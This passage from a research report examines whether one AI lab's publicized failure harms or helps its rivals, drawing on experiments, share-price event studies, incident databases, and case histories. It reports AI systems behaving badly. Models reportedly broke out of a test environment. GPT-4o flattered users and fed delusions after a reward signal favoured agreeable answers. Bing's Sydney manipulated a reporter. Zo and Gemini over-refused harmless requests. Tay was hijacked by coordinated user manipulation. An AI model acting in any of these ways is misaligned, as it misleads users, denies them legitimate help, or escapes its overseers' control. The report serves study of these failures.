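| An algorithm, with or without a person making the final decision | 304 (including a group who read about a person) | Without oversight 5.39, with it 4.30 |
| An algorithm, a person or a brand | 299 | Algorithm 5.14, person 4.46, brand 4.21 |

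The note was one sentence explaining that states hire different contractors, so their algorithms have little in common. Adding it brought the rating for algorithms close to the rating for people. A lab might likewise protect itself without changing its model, by telling customers how that model differs from the one that failed.

The comparison with brands matters most for AI companies, because a chatbot is both an algorithm and a brand. Participants expected failure more from the next algorithm than from the next brand, and they mostly attributed the brand's failure to human decisions. If this holds for chatbots, the damage to other labs depends partly on whether the press blames unpredictable AI, which would hurt them all, or managers who skipped a test, which would hurt mainly their own company.

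Every participant in these studies read about some failure, so the ratings show that people generalize more from algorithms than from humans, but not how far anyone's opinion fell. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included participants who read about no failure. All 720 participants read about an office assistant, described as either a chatbot or a human. The assistant either deliberately installed malicious software, to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software and did its work. Those who read about the sabotage gave worse moral ratings to the assistant and to assistants of the same type in general. The effect on ratings of assistants in general was about as strong for humans as for chatbots.

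In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name and participants rated all AIs or all humans. One AI's misconduct still lowered ratings of AIs in general, while one human's misconduct no longer affected ratings of humans. People may therefore extend blame well beyond the type of product that failed. But Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgments of a hypothetical assistant, and people who think less of AIs may still use one every day.

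*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect that Richardson and colleagues found when people worked with several algorithms on prediction tasks. Poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. When a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. If people carry over only about a third of what they learn between tasks on the same system, they might carry over even less to a competitor's system, but the experiment didn't test that.

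None of these experiments tested whether a failure by one named chatbot makes people trust or use a named rival less. Most participants were online volunteers who answered within minutes of reading a short text, so their answers can't show whether the effect lasts a month. Many of those in the algorithmic transference studies earned 35 or 40 cents.

The government setting also differs in that someone who needs disability benefits can't choose which state's algorithm calculates them, while a ChatGPT user can switch to Gemini. After a failure, that user may trust every chatbot a little less but the failing one much less, and so move to a competitor. The competitor's reputation would then fall while its sales rose. Share prices can help measure the net effect, because they reflect what investors expect from both changes.

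### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. Brown, Corbet and colleagues used a standard four-step version in *Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market contagion?*

1. Estimate the expected return, meaning the percentage by which the share would have moved without the news. Brown and his coauthors worked out how each share usually followed the market over 200 trading days, ending 30 trading days before the accident.
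2. Record the actual return on each day after the news.
3. Subtract the expected return from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over the chosen days.

Suppose an AI company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, and a competitor's chatbot fails in public on day 0.

| Day | Market return | Expected return (1.2 × market) | Actual return | Abnormal return |
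|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.2% | −1.0% |
| 1 | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| Sum | | | | −1.2% |

The calculation puts the cost of the competitor's failure at 1.2 percent of the company's value, or $1.2 billion if the company was worth $100 billion. But share prices also move for other reasons. If this company's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day, and the days are independent, a three-day sum typically varies by

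1.5 × √3 ≈ 2.6 points,

so a loss of 1.2 percent could easily be chance. Researchers reduce this problem by averaging over many firms and many events. Averaging over firms alone helps less, because companies in one industry often rise and fall together.

### What happened to competitors' shares

*Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) examines a single, severe event. It compares Union Carbide with US producers that used chemicals similar to the leaked gas and with producers that did not. Day 0 is the day the *Wall Street Journal* carried the news, but the count starts earlier because Union Carbide's shares had already fallen on the previous trading day.

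| Companies | Abnormal return, day −1 to day 3 | Abnormal return, day −2 to day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide | −25.7% | −25.7% |
| Producers using similar chemicals | −1.9% | +1.1% |
| Other chemical producers | −1.2% | +0.2% |

Similar producers lost somewhat more than the other group, as the theory predicts, but the evidence for that difference is weak because each group's loss is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. Both groups recovered within about a month, but Union Carbide did not. Kalra and colleagues suggest that investors priced the shares lower while the consequences were uncertain, then higher again as the facts became clearer.

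Brown and colleagues studied 60 accidents at US companies between 2000 and 2013, and 580 competitors. When an accident injured or killed fewer than ten people, competitors' shares gained 0.82 percent over the following 30 trading days. Competitors lost 1.20 percent when 10 to 99 people were injured or killed, and 5.05 percent when the number was 100 or more, although only two accidents were that severe. The researchers suggest that customers may switch to competitors, which raises the competitors' value, but that an accident may also alarm people about the whole industry and bring new safety costs. They think the first effect is larger after a minor accident and the second is larger after a major one.

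The explanation is plausible, but two of the figures are doubtful. The study reports a gain of 2.28 percent for all competitors together, which is higher than the result for any of the three groups. That is impossible if the groups make up the whole sample. The average gain after minor accidents may come from a few large gains, because a test that counts winners and losers indicates that most of those competitors did worse than expected.

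A later study supports the point about severe accidents. Corbet, Larkin and McMullan (2018), in *Chemical industry disasters and the sectoral transmission of financial market contagion*, found that larger accidents had the strongest effects on other firms' shares and that smaller competitors' shares became the most volatile. They suspect that investors were expecting new regulation. If so, part of what looks like damage to a shared reputation is pressure from expected regulation, which a firm could reduce by lobbying as well as by operating more safely.

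Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015) argue that when one firm reveals financial misconduct, investors extend the guilt to others in its industry, though not equally. *Research challenges 'stigma effect' for industries with law-breaking companies* (Todesco, 2021) describes research by Lavie and Naumovska in which most of the industry loses value, but a few close competitors may gain by taking the wrongdoer's unhappy customers. Chang and Rim describe the result as depending on how much two firms' markets overlap. As overlap increases, the harm becomes more dominant up to a point, after which the benefit begins to outweigh it.

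*On the tip of the brain* examines a similar case, the 2015 *E. coli* outbreak at Chipotle's Seattle restaurants. While the outbreak was on people's minds, other restaurants' reputations improved only if they served Mexican food and were near a Chipotle, which made them the obvious alternative for anyone avoiding Chipotle.

### What AI labs stand to lose or gain

All of this share-price evidence comes from other industries, and the method is hard to apply to AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in April 2025, when GPT-4o was flattering its users. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did, but it earned most of its money from advertising, so even a large change in its chatbot's prospects might barely have moved the share price. Large technology companies also make up much of the US stock market. If a failure lowered the value of all of them, it would lower the market return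 too, and the calculation would attribute part of the damage to a general market decline.

Belonging to a larger group may also limit how far blame spreads. *Categories as Bulkheads* concludes that blame for Volkswagen's 2015 diesel emissions scandal followed the categories people had in mind, which did not always match who owned what, and that it did not spread throughout the Volkswagen Group. People might similarly blame other chatbots for one chatbot's failure without thinking less of its owner's other products.

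The evidence is mixed on whether one AI lab's failure hurts or helps its competitors. The experiments suggest that people see AI systems as much alike, which should spread the blame. But the leading chatbots compete for the same users, who can often switch in minutes, and most publicized failures injure nobody. In other industries, competitors were most likely to gain under conditions like these. A lab that gains customers from a competitor's failure has little reputational reason to change its own practices. It has more reason to advertise how its product differs, and some of those differences might be real safeguards.

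After another lab's publicized failure, a lab would have reason to fear the same failure in its own product. In the first days after Bhopal, Union Carbide lost more than 13 times as large a share of its value as the most similar producers did, and only those producers recovered within the month. If AI failures similarly hurt the responsible lab far more than its competitors, a lab has much more to gain from finding the same fault in its own models than from protecting the industry's reputation. Labs would then likely check privately for that particular fault after most publicized failures, and start joint safety programs mainly after a severe one or when regulation seems likely.

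## What incident databases show about responses

The three main public collections of AI incidents cover thousands of cases, including many that never became famous, so they give the broadest available picture of what happens after an AI system fails. But they mostly show the company at fault and its critics. The collections rely largely on the press, which will report little about other labs if those labs mostly respond to a competitor's failure by privately checking their own models.

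### How a case gets into a database

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, inspired by aviation's shared accident investigations. Its early entries depended heavily on publicity. According to the database's history page, compilers ran Google searches, opened promising links on the first three pages of results and left out cases that were hypothetical, academic or harmless.

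Anyone can now submit a news article or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), each entry has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and the source documents. It also lists the systems involved, who built them, who used them and who was harmed. The guide warns that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting are probably overrepresented.

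Volunteers maintain the second collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. Its entries also cover ethical issues, consequences and responses, and include a summary and links to the sources.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the third database, the AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents automatically. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the method it used until November 2024. Software processed more than 150,000 English-language articles a day, looking for sentences that linked two names, such as Tesla and Autopilot, to an AI incident. In a test on 339 examples, of which 245 were real incidents, the software found 90 percent of the real incidents, and 89 percent of the examples it flagged were real. False alarms were probably more common in actual use, because most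 sentences in the daily news are not about AI incidents.

### The attempt to collect companies' own accounts

News articles rarely explain why a system failed, so the AI Incident Database tried to get explanations from the companies involved. In December 2022, *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022) announced a form that companies could use to report on their own incidents, as firms already did after cyberattacks. The database promised to praise companies that took part.

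A good response should say what happened, why, what the company did about it and how it will prevent a recurrence. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* gives two examples from existing records. In one, the security company Knightscope explained how its robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping center in 2016. In the other, Facebook described removing a network of fake accounts. The page criticizes both for saying too little about prevention, the part other firms would most need.

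The attempt failed. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 attached reports in the database in March 2025. Editors had tagged 163 reports, across 48 incidents, as responses. Only five were official, proactive statements from a company that had built or used the system, and no company appeared to have submitted its own statement to the database. The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, Knightscope's report and Google's statement about Gemini's images.

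Richards and colleagues found that these statements promised improvement but did not explain what the company had learned or would do differently. This finding may be too harsh on Google, which also published a longer account of the Gemini episode. Even so, other firms could learn very little from five statements across 962 incidents.

### Which incidents draw a response

Most of the other tagged reports recorded what victims, lawmakers or campaigners did, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist or regulator. The companies often blamed a user or another firm. When hospitals found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it.

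Richards and colleagues compared incidents with and without a tagged response. They sorted them by who had built the system and who had used it, and labeled the groups that had been harmed. One might expect more responses when a single, identifiable company was responsible for everything, but they found the reverse. Such incidents made up about 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9.4 percent of the database and 29 percent of those with responses. These percentages imply approximately the following rates:

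| Who built and used the system | Incidents | With a tagged response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same known party | 433 | 16 | 4% |
| Unknown | 90 | 14 | 16% |

The second group is mostly deepfakes, and the responses came from the people around the victims. The best-documented case, with 21 tagged responses, involved fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school. Parents organized, the police investigated and members of Congress reintroduced a bill. The table therefore shows that the public reacts strongly when there is no company to blame, not that anonymous developers are more responsive than Google. Timing may also contribute to the difference, because editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and many deepfake cases are probably recent.

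Companies' responses also seemed to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay abused users, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month of an incident that harmed another organization. Large companies whose systems harmed their own users responded more substantially where a regulator could apply an existing law. Each of these comparisons rests on a few cases, but they fit the older industries' experience that companies do more when an outsider can make them.

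### What companies are reported to have done

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, read 1,060 incident entries from the AIAAIC repository and selected the 671 that had led to something tangible, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences. They used 200 of these to develop a list of ten kinds of action, grouped under four goals. GPT-4 Turbo then coded the full set from the summaries and linked articles. Its codes matched those of human coders on 87 percent of actions in a sample of 200.

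Xiao and colleagues found that about 54 percent of incidents led to an action that acknowledged the harm, and 47 percent to one that assigned responsibility, such as an investigation or lawsuit. Only 15 percent led to a penalty or compensation. About 28 percent led to reform, although the paper's discussion section gives 22 percent. AI companies made public statements in 489 cases and changed a system's design in 109. The paper concludes that responses cluster in "early, symbolic stages".

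That conclusion depends partly on what counts as symbolic. The 671 incidents with a tangible result are 63 percent of the total, and the category of assigning responsibility includes government investigations, which can be costly for a company. Statements are also the response most likely to be recorded, because journalists routinely ask companies for comment. Both denials and apologies count as statements.

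Popchanovska and colleagues had more data but looked at each case less closely. Of their 9,705 entries, 7,027 came from the OECD. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the actions reported in one article per entry and found at least one action in 6,902 entries. It then assigned up to five labels to each of these, but nine entries were lost to a formatting error, leaving 6,893. Of the 32 possible labels, 23 came from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, and the researchers added the other nine, including denial.

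Two people independently labeled 300 of the entries. Their labels overlapped by 66 percent, while the model's overlapped with theirs by 76 and 81 percent. The model was therefore about as consistent as a person, but the boundaries between labels are vague. For example, the entry on OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks was labeled a restriction.

| Kind of response | Xiao and colleagues: share of 1,060 incidents | Popchanovska and colleagues: share of classified entries, by database |
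|---|---|---|
| Legal action | 16.6% (new lawsuits only) | 33.5–44.6% (courts, police and regulators) |
| Restriction or withdrawal | 11.4% removed content or recalled a product; 4.4% discontinued one | 19.5–25.2% |
| Engineering change | 10.6% | No share of entries given |
| Denial | Counted among public statements (51%) | 3.3–4.4% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the second has a broader legal category and leaves out the 2,803 entries in which the model found no response, which raises all its percentages. The shares that Popchanovska and colleagues give for other categories leave about 15 percent of all labels in each database for technical safeguards and internal governance combined. Engineering changes fall under technical safeguards, so they must account for less than that.

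Engineering changes are probably more common than either study suggests. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that retraining, internal testing and changes to monitoring usually stay in private company records, while lawsuits and fines are public. Denial is probably undercounted too, because journalists rarely report on a company that avoids the subject by staying silent. So the figures do not show that companies are sued more often than they repair their products.

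A reported fix may also be only a promise, and the model coded promises the same way as completed fixes. The online publisher CNET told its staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles, and by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. A database that recorded only the first report would show this pause of a few weeks as a withdrawal.

### Why other firms are missing

Xiao and colleagues sorted everyone who acted after an incident into ten groups, including regulators, journalists, affected users and the AI companies responsible. None of the groups was for competitors. They report that most reforms "were confined to a single organization," but this method would tend to produce that result even if competitors had reacted.

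The AI Incident Database has a similar gap. Its original definition limited responses to those from the party allegedly responsible for the system. The 2026 guide includes any concrete action taken because of an incident, apparently even a competitor's. Anthropic's review of its old test records could qualify, since Anthropic named OpenAI's disclosure as the reason. But the guide excludes general policy announcements unless tied to an incident or a defined group of incidents, so a competitor's new policy counts only if a source connects it to the failure.

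Repeated failures are also hard to follow from one company to the next. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) describes "variants," which closely resemble a known incident and must involve the same AI system. If a second company's chatbot fails in the same way as the first company's, the failure gets a separate entry, and editors may or may not link the two.

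The choice of articles makes the problem worse. Popchanovska and colleagues used the first article linked to each incident, which kept heavily covered incidents from dominating their totals. But early articles miss slow responses, and a competitor would normally respond later than the company at fault. Richards and colleagues read all 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents with responses, so they could follow later events. The three incidents with the most tagged responses also had far more reports than the others. Richards and colleagues did not treat the number of reports as a measure of press attention, because one submitter might add dozens and stop when they ran out of time. A long record of responses may therefore reflect a submitter's effort as well as a strong public reaction.

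Incident databases do sometimes record other firms' actions. One entry in the OECD's monitor records that in 2020 several technology companies announced moratoria on selling facial recognition to police. Popchanovska and colleagues use it to illustrate restrictions on sales, a label that would apply equally if only one company had acted. Another entry, about ChatGPT falsely accusing a Norwegian man of killing his sons, was labeled as having led to a restriction. But the restriction in the article was on a different system from ChatGPT: Apple had suspended its own news summaries in the UK. An analyst who counted labels would credit the ChatGPT incident with a response it did not cause.

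### The founder's explanation and proposals

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would also collect incidents and share what they found. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this has not happened as hoped and that the effort is probably at an impasse.

McGregor blames liability law for companies' reluctance to keep incident records. To sue for damages, a plaintiff has to prove that harm occurred, and a company's own incident records may prove it. Courts can order a company to hand over such records, so an honest account of what went wrong could be used against the company. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. Instead of incident records, many companies collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without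 describing anything as harm.

Governments have long shared information about security flaws in software, and companies generally accept this because it helps them defend themselves. But powerful companies have reason to oppose governments publishing a list of AI harms, because it would expose them to lawsuits. Existing laws in the European Union and California require reports to the authorities only for the most serious cases.

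McGregor proposes that companies record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. He suggests that governments start by collecting reports of security incidents and add other kinds later. The long-term aim is "blameless" reporting, in which people disclose failures because they expect the system to prevent a recurrence rather than punish them.

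The proposal for companies is realistic and might help a lab learn more from its own failures, but its competitors would learn little more than they do now. Starting with security would cover a model that breaks into another company's computers but probably not one that flatters its users. Publicity also makes blameless reporting harder because it often brings demands for punishment. Those demands may push other labs to act, but they may also make the failing lab less willing to explain what went wrong.

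### A database built to measure spread

Existing databases have one entry per incident. To measure spread, a database would need one entry for each combination of a failure and another firm, and its editors would have to choose the firms before looking for reactions. Otherwise they would find the firms that had announced something and miss those that had done nothing. Anthropic's entry for OpenAI's 2026 disclosure might look like this:

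| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure and date of disclosure | OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment; July 21, 2026 |
| Other firm | Anthropic |
| Practice before | Ran some cybersecurity tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring |
| Response and date | Began a review covering 141,006 test runs; July 23, 2026 |
| Evidence | The company's published findings |
| Stated reason | OpenAI's disclosure |
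| Other pressures | Its own incidents, which the review uncovered |
| Step reached | 3, or 4 if real-time monitoring runs in all later tests |

Editors can often use news reports to document public statements and new laws. If a firm has published no findings, it may have changed nothing or fixed the problem without announcing it. To find out which, editors would have to test its products before and after the failure, and again with each new model.

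This database would be much smaller. Checking five other firms on three dates for each of fifty failures would take 750 judgments. Testing before each failure would be the hardest part, because nobody knows in advance which fault will become a scandal. Editors would need to run a broad set of tests on every major model at regular intervals and keep the results. The fifty failures should include some that got little coverage, for comparison.

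## Case histories: Tay, Bing, Gemini images and the flattering GPT-4o

Incident databases mostly don't record how other firms responded to a failure, but a researcher can look for those responses in company posts, news reports and later product documents by following one famous case. Such a case history shows the order of events and the reasons people gave for their decisions, but not what the other firms would have done without the failure. Companies also have little reason to admit borrowing a safeguard from an embarrassed competitor.

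The four cases run from 2016 to 2025. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have since replaced all the systems involved, so the cases are useful for understanding how the industry reacted but not as a guide to current chatbots.

### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter as a chatbot that would learn from the people who talked to it. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes two weaknesses in the design. Tay absorbed new material immediately, and a "repeat after me" function let any user dictate a tweet. An organized group of trolls used both, and Tay was soon denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company apologized and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a "critical oversight".

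Microsoft didn't repair Tay but replaced it nine months later with Zo, a chatbot on the messaging app Kik that had the manner of a teenage girl. When a reporter tested Zo for Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, it refused to discuss Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit or Black Lives Matter. After the four refusals, it suggested discussing who invented the pickle.

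The filters reacted to certain words regardless of context. When Quartz's writer, who tested Zo for more than a year, told it "I get bullied sometimes", it responded with sympathy. When the writer added "for being Muslim", Zo answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but chatted happily about going to church. The filters also failed to block some offensive answers. In 2017 Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent", and Microsoft said it had taken action to stop such answers. Researchers who later tested Zo found that it sometimes went along with negative stereotypes.

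Publicity had led Microsoft to adopt this patch of strict filters, which was still largely in place in July 2018, at least a year and a half later. By then, publicity had also led the company to loosen the filters for a few terms, shortly after Quartz asked about them.

*Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as calling Tay "one of the catalyzing events" that convinced the company to "get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics". Microsoft wrote principles and tried to build them into its work, so its staff already knew which checks to carry out when OpenAI's new models arrived. If Scott is right, Microsoft reached step 4 on the scale, a standing practice. But he was speaking seven years later, while promoting a product built on those models, and had a reason to present an old embarrassment as the start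 of a success.

The effect on other firms is harder to establish. Google had a capable chatbot called Meena years before ChatGPT appeared. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report, says some Google employees worried about the risks of such programs because of what had happened to Tay. Google described Meena publicly in 2020. The team that built it wanted to give outsiders at least limited access, but Google's leaders refused. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, they said Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness.

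Reporters often linked Tay to Google's refusal to offer a public demonstration of Meena until it had checked the chatbot for safety and bias. MIT Technology Review brought up Tay as a reason to approve of that decision. Gizmodo made the same comparison in 2022, when Google was explaining why it still held back Meena's successor, LaMDA. In both articles, the reporter made the link, not Google.

The principles that Google cited date from 2018. Google published them after its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and after it angered the public by demonstrating Duplex, an AI that telephoned restaurants without disclosing that it was a machine. Google grew more cautious as further disputes followed. The researcher Timnit Gebru left in 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the risks of language models, and in 2022 Google fired an engineer who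 had claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Google also had a search business to protect, which even a perfectly behaved chatbot might have harmed. Tay was at most one of several reasons for Google's caution, though employees themselves brought it up.

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021), which several researchers at Facebook (now Meta) helped write, sorts the dangers of chatbots into three kinds and names one after Tay. A system shows the "Instigator (Tay) effect" when it produces harmful content itself. A "Yea-sayer" agrees with harmful things that users say, and an "Impostor" gives unsafe advice in an emergency. The researchers also published software that developers could use to check for such faults before releasing a model. They compared the checks to the small tests programmers run on ordinary code, which can reveal particular errors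 but can't prove that none remain.

This work is good evidence that a competitor's researchers had studied the failure, but it came five years later and had other causes too. Dinan and colleagues mention proposed European rules and growing public attention as reasons testing had become urgent. Publishing the tests also did not oblige Facebook to run them on its products.

Meta's products became cautious. Its chatbot BlenderBot, released three months before ChatGPT, changed the subject when users brought up religion, much as Microsoft's Zo had. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the public found it boring "because it was made safe". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reports that large technology companies had been "skittish" since debacles like Tay, and that some Google employees were frustrated because fear of bad publicity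 kept new technology from becoming a product. Even so, Meta left BlenderBot online after it made racist comments.

Firms that already screened what users taught their chatbots had little to learn from Tay and could reasonably treat it as Microsoft's own mistake. Pandorabots, which hosts chatbots, required a human supervisor to approve anything a user taught a bot before the bot repeated it to others. Its chief executive told Quartz that trolls had tried several times to corrupt one of its best-known bots and failed.

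The large companies became less cautious soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, and Meta employees circulated memos asking for faster approval. Gebru said Google had been slow because it had no business reason to risk its reputation, and that ChatGPT gave it one.

Google's repeated refusals to release a chatbot look like step 4 while they lasted, although Tay was only part of the reason for them. They were also a fragile safety practice. A company that keeps its chatbot private protects the public but learns little about how the chatbot will behave with millions of strangers, and it has to find out quickly once it decides to compete.

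### Bing's "Sydney" persona, February 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to its new Bing search engine, which included a chatbot based on an OpenAI model. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes became hostile or declared its love, and called itself Sydney, an internal code name. It compared one Associated Press reporter to Hitler and tried to persuade a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife (Fortune, 2023). Scott's remarks about the lessons of Tay had appeared days before these reports.

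*Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reported on February 17 that the company was considering limits, and Microsoft imposed them the same day, allowing users five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and that most people found their answers within five exchanges.

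The cap worked because, for each reply, Microsoft's software gave the model the recent conversation along with the user's latest message, the company's instructions and the top search results. A hostile exchange therefore became part of the input for the next answer, and ending the session cleared it. The cap was only a patch, because it reduced the model's opportunities to go wrong without changing the model.

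Microsoft began loosening the cap within a week:

| Date in 2023 | Exchanges per session | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| Five days later | 6 | 60 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

The second row comes from Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* and the later ones from Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*. The session limit grew sixfold in three and a half months, but the numbers don't show why. Microsoft may have given in to users who had complained about the short sessions. It was also changing the product daily, so it may have corrected the model and no longer needed so tight a limit.

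Microsoft also said that its internal testing would not typically have found long and intricate conversations like these. Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again* calls this disingenuous, because Microsoft employees had raised concerns about the chatbot in November 2022. Microsoft's statement could still be true, since an employee can notice a worrying reply without the company having a systematic test for it.

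Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document from that April, suggests that the testing improved. It describes the cap as a measure against "conversational drift" and also describes a method for testing whole conversations. Experts wrote templates for exchanges that might turn harmful. A second AI then played the user and talked to Bing, and GPT-4 labeled the results under guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with people's. Microsoft updated these measurements each time the product changed. The method could find the sort of failure that reporters had found by talking to the chatbot for hours. This is a plausible instance of step 4, but the cause is uncertain because Microsoft did not say when it built the method or whether the February reports had prompted it.

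Google released its chatbot, Bard, on March 21, about a month after Microsoft imposed the cap. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, listed "capping the number of exchanges in a dialogue" among the guardrails meant to keep conversations helpful and on topic, and did not mention Bing. SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* linked Google's cap to Bing, noting that many of Bing's weirdest replies had come at the end of long exchanges. Google would not disclose its limit. Its help page said Bard's ability to keep track of a conversation was "purposefully limited for now", according to Search Engine Land, so Google, like Microsoft, presented the restriction as temporary.

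Of all the responses in the first three cases, Bard's cap looks most like one lab copying another's fix, because both the timing and the choice of safeguard fit. But Google had been testing LaMDA, the model behind Bard, for years, and could have discovered for itself that long conversations go wrong. Timing can be misleading, as another of Google's precautions shows. In the same week that Bing's strange replies were spreading, Google told employees who were correcting Bard's answers not to "describe Bard as a person, imply emotion, or claim to have human-like experiences" (Search Engine Land published the list). Google had ample reason to write such a rule without looking at Microsoft, because it had dismissed an engineer the year before for publicizing the claim that LaMDA was sentient, even though the rule reads like a reaction to Sydney.

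Reviewers found Bard tamer than Bing. The Associated Press reporter saw none of Bing's disturbing tendencies in it. Digital Trends noted that Bing would argue relentlessly in defense of its mistakes, whereas Bard conceded. When the reviewer corrected Bard about the prices of two graphics cards, it agreed and moved on, which looked like an improvement in 2023.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had supplied Bing's model, publicly called the current AI tools "somewhat broken". His statement is an example of step 2, and Google's cap is an example of step 3. Neither became a norm, because the leading chatbots soon allowed conversations far longer than 30 exchanges and few critics faulted a company for having no limit.

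### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later it stopped the app from making pictures of people, after users shared historically inaccurate images, such as ones showing German soldiers of the Second World War as Black or Asian. Critics on the political right accused the company of bias against white people.

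Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, someone walking a dog, but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Both faults came from precautions. Earlier image generators tended to show mostly white people, and OpenAI had adjusted DALL-E 2 in 2022 to make its pictures more diverse. Google applied the same lesson too broadly. Zo had failed similarly, when a filter meant to prevent racist remarks led it to snub Muslim and Jewish teenagers. A safeguard added in response to one scandal can therefore cause another, especially if nobody tests it on ordinary requests.

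Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff. He promised changes including "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming" (Michigan Public, 2024). Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. That promise is step 2, but what Google did with the feature is better evidence. It kept pictures of people switched off for about six months, until late August, then brought them back with a newer image model. Paying subscribers got them first, and the app still refused to make realistic pictures of identifiable people or of children. Google was competing hard for users at the time, so it probably wouldn't have gone without a popular feature for that long if a new line in the instructions could have fixed the problem.

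Within weeks of Google's pause, reporters obtained similar pictures from Meta's and Adobe's image generators, including pictures of America's founders as people of color. Google withdrew its feature within days and later rebuilt it, but neither Meta nor Adobe is known to have withdrawn theirs. This is close to a fair comparison of how firms respond with and without heavy publicity, which famous failures usually don't allow, because the companies' tools had nearly the same flaw and only Google's attracted weeks of coverage.

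The comparison is imperfect because Google's reputation rests on giving accurate information, so historically inaccurate images damaged it more than they damaged Adobe, whose customers use its tools to make illustrations. Meta and Adobe may also have adjusted their models without announcing it. Still, publicity seems to have influenced which firms acted more than the fault itself did, and the public evidence shows Meta and Adobe only at step 1 or 2.

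One reason may be that nobody agreed on the correct behavior, and tests spread more easily when firms can agree on what counts as failing. A firm that wanted to avoid Google's embarrassment had to decide how diverse pictures of "a doctor" or "a medieval king" should be, and any answer would annoy some people.

### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. Users soon found that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they shared, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days after the release.

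The company published a short statement on April 29 and an unusually detailed account of the training fault on May 2. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal favored agreeable answers. Together with other changes, it weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

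OpenAI also explained why nobody had stopped the release. Its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of that research part of its pre-launch checks. Managers gave the encouraging results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

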